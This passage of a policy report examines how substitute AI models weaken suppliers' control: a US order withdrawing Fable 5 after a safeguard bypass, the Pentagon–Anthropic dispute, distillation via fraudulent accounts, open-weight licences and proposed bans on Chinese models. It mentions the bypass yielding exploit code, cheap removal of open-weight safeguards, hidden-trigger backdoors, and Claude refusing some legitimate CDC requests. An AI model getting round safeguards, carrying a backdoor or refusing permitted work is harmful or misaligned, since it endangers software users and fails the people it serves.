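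The argument has force because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a broad enough bypass would have made them available to every Fable 5 customer worldwide. Officials could lift a suspension within weeks, but they could not reverse anything a foreign intelligence service did with the model while it remained available. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

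This kind of denial still served a purpose despite open-weight models. In the British government's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got less than half as far as the best American models, so a foreign service that lost access to Mythos-level hacking ability in June could not have downloaded a replacement.

Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. All eight it tried on the exploit succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, one of a family of open-weight models. If those tests are right, the ability the bypass exposed was already available to anyone, and withdrawing Fable 5 could not deny it to China or Russia.

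Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though it also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government's case is stronger if officials feared a wider bypass would follow. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said someone would probably find one eventually, but none was known by 30 June. Kessler gave the committee no technical details, so outsiders can't judge how likely officials thought a wider bypass was.

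### The critics' case

Critics argued that the order hurt defenders and allies. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). Axios reported that losing the model had set back allied countries' cyber capabilities. The order was aimed at foreign spies, but it cut off all of Mythos 5's users for two weeks. They were a small group doing defensive work, many of them in the United States.

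Others objected to the procedure. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged all of them by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

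The criticism most relevant to substitution is that the order drove customers to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) argued that potential customers had learned not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential, that firms now wanted a fallback, and that the most capable open-weight models all came from Chinese companies. This view was especially common in Europe.

The data mostly contradict the claim that customers left at once. GLM-5.2 grew about as fast as expected from its quality and price, Fable 5's volume came back within weeks, and more American businesses paid Anthropic after the ban than before it. The claim about trust is harder to test. Ramp covers American businesses, and the OpenRouter and Vercel figures don't separate European customers, who had the most reason to feel exposed. A company that signed up with a second supplier in July but has not yet sent it any work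 would appear in none of these records, though it could leave within hours if the government repeated the ban.

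## Contracts, licences and company commitments

The order against Fable 5 blocked access for everyone. Suppliers more often grant access to a model with conditions, such as a ban on hacking or on using its answers to train a competitor. These conditions restrain customers only if the supplier can detect and respond to breaches, or if customers have their own reasons to comply. The threat of a response deters customers less if they can switch to another model, and may not deter them at all if they already hold the weights.

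### What a host can see and do

A supplier that runs a model on its own machines receives every request, knows which account sent it, and can check it with a classifier as it arrives. When the supplier finds a breach, it can refuse the request, send it to a weaker model (as Anthropic does with some Fable 5 requests), slow the account down or close the account. It can do this without going to court, and customers who think it made a mistake have to complain to get the decision changed.

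Courts have played little part in enforcing these terms so far. In their 2024 article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts for breaches of their terms but had not sued anyone for damages or an injunction. The terms give the supplier a reason to close an account, and it can do so because it controls the machines that run the model.

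Even a closed developer can give up that control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies. Safeguards in the commercial Claude detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. Anthropic also can't see the government's requests, or change or shut down a copy it has delivered, so its usage policy for the military was only a written promise.

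| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Refuse requests, limit or close the account |
| Claude Gov, on government systems | The government and its contractors | Complain, sue, or withhold the next model |
| Open-weight model, through a host | The host | Ask the host to act, or rely on the licence |
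| Open-weight model, on the user's machines | The user | Rely on the licence, if it ever finds out |

When a customer moves from the top row to the bottom row, the supplier loses both its evidence and its means of responding. Built-in safeguards don't make up for this loss, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them for a few hundred dollars, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

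### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important test of a use restriction so far involved the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department evidently accepted these limits, because it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in place.

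In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, replied that law and policy already barred both uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

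On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had intended for saboteurs, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

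#### Why fight over a rule nobody could enforce

Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The District Court found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing so, and that the government had not rebutted this. The department was therefore opposing a condition that Anthropic had no way to enforce or monitor.

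Part of the explanation must be that a large institution with lawyers takes contract terms seriously even when nobody is monitoring it. Anthropic's staff also asked about the military's use of Claude. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used the model, whether Claude had played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also objected that, under one proposal, officials would have had to phone Anthropic for permission to make an exception.

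The government's position can be defended without alleging sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which the judge agreed the department was free to do, but a much weaker one for punishing a supplier for refusing.

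Refusals built into a model take effect even if the user ignores the contract, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which needed Anthropic's help to get them through.

#### How long replacement took

Some civilian agencies turned Claude off within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Replacing a model is much harder than turning it off. On 2 March, the health department was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and what they could use instead.

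The military had more to replace, because Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's system for choosing targets, which American forces were using in the war with Iran. McNamee reported in Capital Brief that they would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start the move, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

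The department had given itself 180 days to replace Claude, a deadline that fell in early September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Claude by 20 October, more than a month late (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*). The replacement took nearly eight months, even though the department had plenty of money and several good alternatives from the start. Security testing explains some of the delay, since the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

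The named replacements were all closed models. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Their models joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal on 31 August, Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). So a use restriction can fail without any open-weight model if one capable supplier will provide a model without it. Some conditions survived the change of supplier. OpenAI's agreement, as amended in March, barred the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using its services unless the contract was modified again.

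It is unclear whether the military ended up with worse models. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the fight against Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the portal, which had no API and no way to build agents, so the comparison is little evidence of the models' quality.

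Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake. The department now has several, so the next supplier that wants to attach a condition will have less bargaining power, because the department can leave in much less than eight months.

#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused one of the laws. Michael responded that Anthropic remained a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The department could still rely on the other law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's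 view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

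After the appeals ruling, any supplier that insists on a restriction in a government contract may now lose its place in the department's supply chain as well as the contract. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement.

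In April 2026, weeks after the ban, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, despite the label. No open-weight model came close to Mythos at the time, and the government couldn't get the same capability elsewhere.

### Terms against distillation

Suppliers of closed models forbid customers from using the models' outputs to train competing models. Customers who break this rule by distilling a model help build a substitute, which later makes all the supplier's other terms easier to refuse.

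In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee earlier that month. The counts are Anthropic's own, and both accusers compete with the companies they name.

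Distillation is hard to spot, probably because it can involve so little traffic. The campaign averaged under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, the campaign would total 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Anthropic's models received through OpenRouter in one week of June. At $15 per million tokens, it would have earned Anthropic at most $480,000.

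If the rival then publishes its weights, the supplier has helped to improve the alternative available to all its customers, including those who followed the rules. The size of the improvement is hard to estimate. Pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens, so 32 billion can't supply most of its knowledge. They could still improve particular skills, such as long programming jobs, in which closed models have kept a lead.

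The terms bind only people who agreed to them, so somebody who downloads a distilled model from Hugging Face has no contract with Anthropic. Henderson and Lemley also think bans on building competitors are probably harder to enforce than bans on harmful use, partly because copyright mostly doesn't cover what a model writes. That leaves the supplier with closing accounts, and its rule against Chinese-owned firms doesn't help when the accounts are false. Looking harder for distillers can also drive users away, as happened when Alibaba dropped Claude Code over its hidden detection code.

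### Licences on open weights

An open-weight developer can't shut off copies of its model that others have downloaded. Instead, it publishes the weights with a licence that sets the terms for copying, changing and using them. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes the licence of Meta's Llama 3.2, and *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) describes two newer Chinese licences.

| Licence | Condition | Who has to meet it |
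|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | No use for a list of forbidden purposes | Everyone |
| Llama 3.2 | Get a separate licence from Meta | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Show the model's name prominently in the product | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Z.ai's new licence | Pass a security review first | Cloud companies with over $10 billion in annual revenue |

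DeepSeek publishes its models under one of the most permissive licences and asks for no share of anyone's revenue.

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because a training process produces them, not a human author. If that is right, nobody needs Meta's permission to copy Llama, and the licence's restrictions on use bind only people who accepted it as a contract. Someone who gets the file from a friend may never have accepted the licence. American courts could still rule that copyright protects weights.

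Licences are also hard to enforce in practice. A developer has to learn of a breach, find out who committed it and sue them in some jurisdiction, and even a successful suit doesn't delete the copies of the model. Nobel and colleagues give the example of badLlama, a version of Llama with its safeguards removed, which plausibly violated Meta's licence but still circulated. Conditions on large companies, like those in Kimi K3's licence, are more promising because such companies can be found and sued.

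### Cursor's Composer 2

The American coding-tool maker Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Its announcement described Cursor's further training but didn't name the base model. Within 24 hours, a developer found an identifier in the API logs that began with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose licence required large products to display its name. According to 王, Cursor was taking in about $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's revenue threshold.

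Moonshot employees then pointed out that the two models split text into tokens identically, and said nobody had asked for permission. Cursor's founder admitted that Kimi K2.5 was the strongest base the company had tried and that leaving out the credit had been a mistake. On the third day, Moonshot's official account described the arrangement as an authorised partnership in which Cursor used the model through the host Fireworks. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months later, the first sentence of the announcement named the base model.

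Cursor may not have broken the licence. A commercial agreement through Fireworks might have replaced the attribution rule, in which case the employees who complained didn't know about it. Or the two companies may have resolved the matter afterwards. The credit appeared without any court involvement.

This is weak evidence that licences work, because the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. Anyone who used the product could see the breach, the identifier revealed it, and the remedy was one line of text. Cursor also had reasons to stay on good terms with Moonshot, whose next model it might want early. A more careful company would have renamed the model in its logs, and outsiders would have had no logs to read if a ministry had been running K2.5 on its own machines.

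The Japanese company Rakuten had a similar embarrassment two days earlier. It presented a new model as Japan's strongest, and within 12 hours outsiders had recognised that it was based on DeepSeek-V3. Rakuten had left out the original licence file and added it after complaints. Some American companies evidently prefer customers not to notice that a model has a Chinese base. When Thomson Reuters announced its own model in August, it said only that it was built on a strong open-source foundation, and its technology chief named Alibaba's Qwen3.5 only when an interviewer asked.

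Composer 2 also shows how a model's abilities can spread beyond the terms that once covered them. If Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is right and Kimi K2.5 benefited, then an American competitor obtained a little of what Claude's terms were meant to protect, under a valid licence from another company.

### When a rival's release becomes a reason to relax

AI companies also make commitments to the public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set capability levels at which the company must add protections. Customers cannot refuse these commitments, but substitutes weaken them in another way, because a rival may release the same capability without the protections while the company holds back.

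OpenAI included this possibility in the April 2025 version of its framework. It may lower its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, reasoning that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace.

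All of this rests on marginal-risk reasoning, which is often correct for a single release. Once anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, a closed model's refusal to write it provides very little protection.

If each developer compares its release only with what is already available, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the best unguarded model succeeds at 20% of some set of attacks, and every developer promises that its release will add no more than five points to the current figure. The first release raises it to 25%, the second to 30%, and the tenth to 70%, even though every developer has kept its promise and described its own release accurately. Measuring each release against the original 20% would have ruled out the second one. But once other developers' models had reached 70%, a developer that still used the original baseline would be turning away legitimate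 users and preventing almost nothing.

If the rival is an open-weight model with no working safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet OpenAI's condition that its own stay stronger than the rival's. A third company could then cite OpenAI's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

Hosted and open-weight models of equal ability can also pose different risks. People can use a hosted model without their own chips and with little skill, so loosening its safeguards helps a fraudster with a laptop far more than a ministry that could have run an open-weight model anyway. The host also sees what its users ask for, and a company that relaxes its safeguards may stop monitoring those requests.

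Someone also has to decide when a rival's model is comparable, and OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to OpenAI. After GLM-5.3 came out, a company that wanted to loosen its rules could cite Z.ai's benchmark win over Mythos 5, and one that didn't could cite Epoch AI's combined measure, which was less favourable to GLM-5.3.

Developers sometimes restrict their models even when they could argue that similar models are already available. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyberattack material although a model with comparable hacking skill was already public. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards in June even though its own tests had shown that other models could write the same exploit, but by then the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market.

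## Attempts to restrict the open-weight models themselves

If users can escape a supplier's terms by switching to an open-weight model, a government may try to block access to that model too. It can't recall the weights, so it has to target its own staff and contractors, the company that trained the model, the hosts that run it, the sites that distribute it, or everyone who might use it. The United States has debated such measures since 2025, but by December 2026 it had adopted only the narrower ones.

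| Measure | How it works | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | An agency blocks the model on its own machines | In force for DeepSeek at the Department of War and some other agencies |
| Exclusion from federal contracts | Contractors lose work if they use the model | In force for DeepSeek at the Department of War; a government-wide rule is only a proposal |
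| Trade penalties on developers | American firms need a licence to supply the developer | Zhipu (Z.ai) is on the Entity List; DeepSeek and Moonshot were not by mid-October |
| Duties on hosts | A host must vouch for the model and pay for any breach | Not in force; the White House considered an order in 2025 |
| Duties on download sites | A site must remove certain models or check who downloads them | Not in force |
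| General ban on use | Nobody in the country may run the model | Not in force |

An agency can ban a model from its own devices without a new law, because it decides what runs on them. Rules for contractors reach much further. A July letter from Senator Cotton's office proposed extending the Department of War's DeepSeek rule to other Chinese models and to contractors across the government. A large company with one federal contract might find it easier to drop a model everywhere than to prove that none of its federal work uses the model.

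The effect of trade penalties is less clear. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes an Entity List designation as effectively cutting off American access to a developer's models. Under Stout's narrower reading of the law in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a designation limits what American firms may supply to the listed company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models, and export rules generally don't cover freely published software.

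Zhipu's record supports Stout's argument. The company has been on the list since January 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 accounted for nearly 7% of OpenRouter's prompt tokens within two weeks of its release in June 2026. The listing may still slow Zhipu's development of later models by making American chips harder to buy.

In June an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

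In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can search trillions of parameters for hidden behaviour, so few would have given that guarantee. The order would probably have worked as a ban on commercial hosting of Chinese models.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

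Axios reported on 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, that officials were reviving these ideas. The year before, colleagues worried about stifling innovation had blocked the host order, the Entity List plan, a security advisory and a set of supply-chain rules, but some of them had since left.

On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Kratsios also defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests this distinction could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

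Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so they could still have been kept private, but the US government had no authority over Moonshot. The Chinese government did, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that it was apparently considering export restrictions of its own. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

Nearly 200 startups, including the privacy company Proton and the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and other officials on 22 July. They warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and they asked for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The companies were lobbying, and their prediction can't be checked in advance.

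The extra cost could be large. In 2025, open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 87% less than closed models with equal scores. At that price gap, a startup paying $20,000 a month for open-weight models would pay about $150,000 for closed ones. It would avoid much of the increase by switching to American open-weight models, if they suited its product.

Two days later, larger companies published their own letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed it, according to Lawfare. Many of them have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can earn money when customers run models that others give away.

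#### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post of 17 July, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. Companies build data centres because they expect to charge for the models they train there. A free model of nearly the same quality limits what they can charge, so they invest less and AI advances more slowly. Ball argued that if nobody can earn money from models, the state will end up paying for them, an outcome he called "full AI communism".

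Stout replied that customers who value the best models will keep paying for them, and that if they stop, the extra quality wasn't worth the price. He added that Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows without ending investment in software. Companies made their money from other things, such as the applications and cloud services that run on Linux.

Stout's reply doesn't fully answer Ball, because a short lead can be valuable and still not earn back the cost of a new model. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns its developer $1 billion a month until an open-weight equal appears. The investment would be profitable with a twelve-month lead but not with a three-month one. Ball's mechanism is therefore plausible, but in July open-weight suppliers still received only 8.6% of the spending on Vercel's service, so they had not yet taken much of the closed developers'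 income. People who want AI to advance more slowly might also accept Ball's premise but see it as a reason to support open weights.

Ball expected the administration to have agencies publish warnings about Chinese models, and remarked that a warning "needn't be that well justified" to make regulated companies back off. He didn't call for a ban, and he thought officials should avoid scaring the largest cloud companies out of hosting the models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

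#### Amodei's essay

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in an essay that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for war or repression. It could do that in secret, whether or not American companies use its published models.

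He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that powerful models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase these dangers, because it is hard to add safeguards to them or monitor their use. But he points out that a ban on business use would stop only legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips and distillation, along with mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An American testing rule could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but not a Chinese company such as Moonshot. Amodei accepted that testing would have to include China to be effective. He thought limited cooperation was possible, since China also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

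Tech Policy Press took a similar position. It called bans a terrible idea but said the industry campaign went too far if it aimed to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

In August the White House left open models out of its framework for voluntary government reviews. The framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October officials had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

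### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published "Beijing's AI Playbook", the results of a seven-month investigation. They had asked three American companies how they used Chinese models, and presented the answers as examples of a wider trend.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, is built partly on Kimi K2.5.

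Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so a rule against paying Alibaba would not have affected Airbnb's use of Qwen. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

The chairmen made twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones, which do not include a general ban on private use. Congress would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate the models systematically, and set a standard for where models come from. It would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and fund an effort to build American open-weight models. All were still proposals in December.

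#### Years or months

The chairmen warned that once Chinese models had become established, removing them would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They cited the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei as a precedent. A House committee called its equipment a threat in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE.

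Evidence from individual organizations suggests a shorter time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and the Pentagon took nearly eight months to replace Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites "months of work" to replace a model adapted from a Chinese one. Replacing a phone network requires sending crews to towers, whereas a company can often test a new model alongside the old one and switch in stages. Replacement across the whole economy could still plausibly take years, because the government would first have to find all the adapted copies.

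### The security arguments

The chairmen think a Chinese model's behaviour may differ from an American one's in ways that ordinary tests miss. For example, a developer could train a model to write secure code except when a particular phrase appears in the request. Downloading the weights doesn't protect the user from this, since nobody can find such a rule by inspecting them. CNAS (2026), a think tank, also warns that the spread of Chinese systems can embed security weaknesses abroad without further action from Beijing.

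Such a flaw is hard to prove or rule out, and Ball's remark about thinly justified warnings is a reason to ask for evidence. The chairmen accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The possibility of a hidden trigger seems enough reason to keep an untested model out of a weapons system or the controls of a power station, where one failure could do great damage, but it is a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using one to summarise support calls.

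The chairmen also worry about dependence on Chinese models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Stout doubts that a laboratory giving models away could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. He is right about weights already public, because nobody can start charging for a copy that a company already has. But the developer can charge for the next model, and a company that has built its products around Qwen might pay.

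The chairmen also point to misuse. They report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from the Zhipu model for a few thousand dollars. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial firms using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

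These harms are real, but barring DoorDash from using DeepSeek would not have protected the South Korean banks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction meant to prevent such harms would have to come before publication, when only the developer and its own government can act.

### Enforcing a ban on a hosted model

If the United States banned Kimi K3, officials could easily find the companies hosting it, because hosts advertise their models and prices. The large American hosts have offices, bank accounts and often government customers, so they would find an order hard to ignore. Each host would then remove the model, cutting off all its customers at once. Officials could check compliance by opening an account and sending a request.

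This approach also has a stronger legal basis. The president's main emergency powers over foreign trade do not cover "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects a ban on a free model file to face the same objection, and thinks restrictions on services and transactions have a better chance in court. Plaintiffs who challenged the encryption controls of the 1990s argued that the government was restricting speech, and users of model weights could try the same argument.

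Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips, so most of its users rely on a host. A ban on hosting it would therefore affect a far larger share of users than a similar ban on a model that runs on one chip. A determined customer could still move to a host in another country, including the developer, Moonshot, but a business with more to lose would probably choose a permitted model.

The rule would be harder to apply to companies that rent machines and install a model themselves, as Airbnb appears to do. The cloud company may know only that a customer is using its chips. If the ban covered cloud companies, they would have to inspect their customers' work, and a customer could have renamed the model. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by renting machines.

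### Enforcing a ban on a private copy

Officials would first have to find out who had a copy of the model. No complete list exists, because people can get it from a mirror site or from each other. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to download on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second.

Officials would then have to recognise the model, which its owner can rename and retrain. API logs revealed Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5, but outsiders have no such logs for a model run on a private machine. Even if officials found a copy and ordered its owner to delete it, they could not be sure it was the only one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

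Many owners would obey anyway. A bank has auditors and lawyers and could lose its licence, so it wouldn't keep an illegal model to save money. The proposed bill of materials relies on this kind of user. A federal contractor that lied about the models in its product would risk losing the contract and facing a fraud case.

An American ban on Chinese models would do little to restrain people with little to lose or those outside American authority, such as a criminal in another country or a sanctioned ministry with its own chips. The security case for a ban is mostly about these users. The ban would most easily reach American software firms, which pose little danger.

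#### Download sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so the government could order it to remove a model, though probably only casual users would give up.

The order would also have to cover adapted versions, of which Qwen alone has more than 100,000, because users could otherwise download one of those instead of Alibaba's original files. To comply, Hugging Face would have to trace the ancestry of every uploaded model, and it would probably remove some harmless ones by mistake.

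### American open-weight models as the rival answer

Cotton, the House chairmen and the signatories of the industry letter all want more competitive American open-weight models. The chairmen conceded that American developers had not matched the price, performance and flexibility that draw businesses to Chinese models. Eleven days after their report, Amazon published Ergo, but it trailed the best Chinese model by nearly three months.

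Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Most governments, universities and startups can't train a leading model themselves, so they will build on one they can download.

A good American open-weight model would address some of the security concerns. Companies that feared hidden flaws in Chinese models would have an alternative, and Beijing could no longer threaten them by withholding its next release. The US government would also have authority over the developer, so it could require tests before publication or ask the company to offer the model through an API for a few weeks first.

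Once its weights are published, an American model is as hard to control as a Chinese one. A foreign ministry that Anthropic refuses to serve could download Ergo, and Amazon would not see what the ministry did with it. Better American open-weight models would further weaken cutoffs by American suppliers, because a closed supplier's leverage depends on how good the substitute is, regardless of which country it comes from.

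Someone also has to pay for these models. Ball recalls that while he was in government, startups lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where they would train models and give them away. Stout thinks private companies can supply free models, as they supply free software, when the models help them sell something else. Amazon, for example, can earn money by renting out the machines on which customers run Ergo. That support lasts only while it suits the company. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, kept its April 2026 model closed.

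## Policies that do not depend on exclusive control of a model

Cutoffs and bans are meant to keep people from using a particular model, which is hard once they can copy it or find another. Other policies act on something that stays scarce after the weights are public, such as advanced chips, time to prepare, or the materials an attacker needs. These policies also have loopholes and drawbacks.

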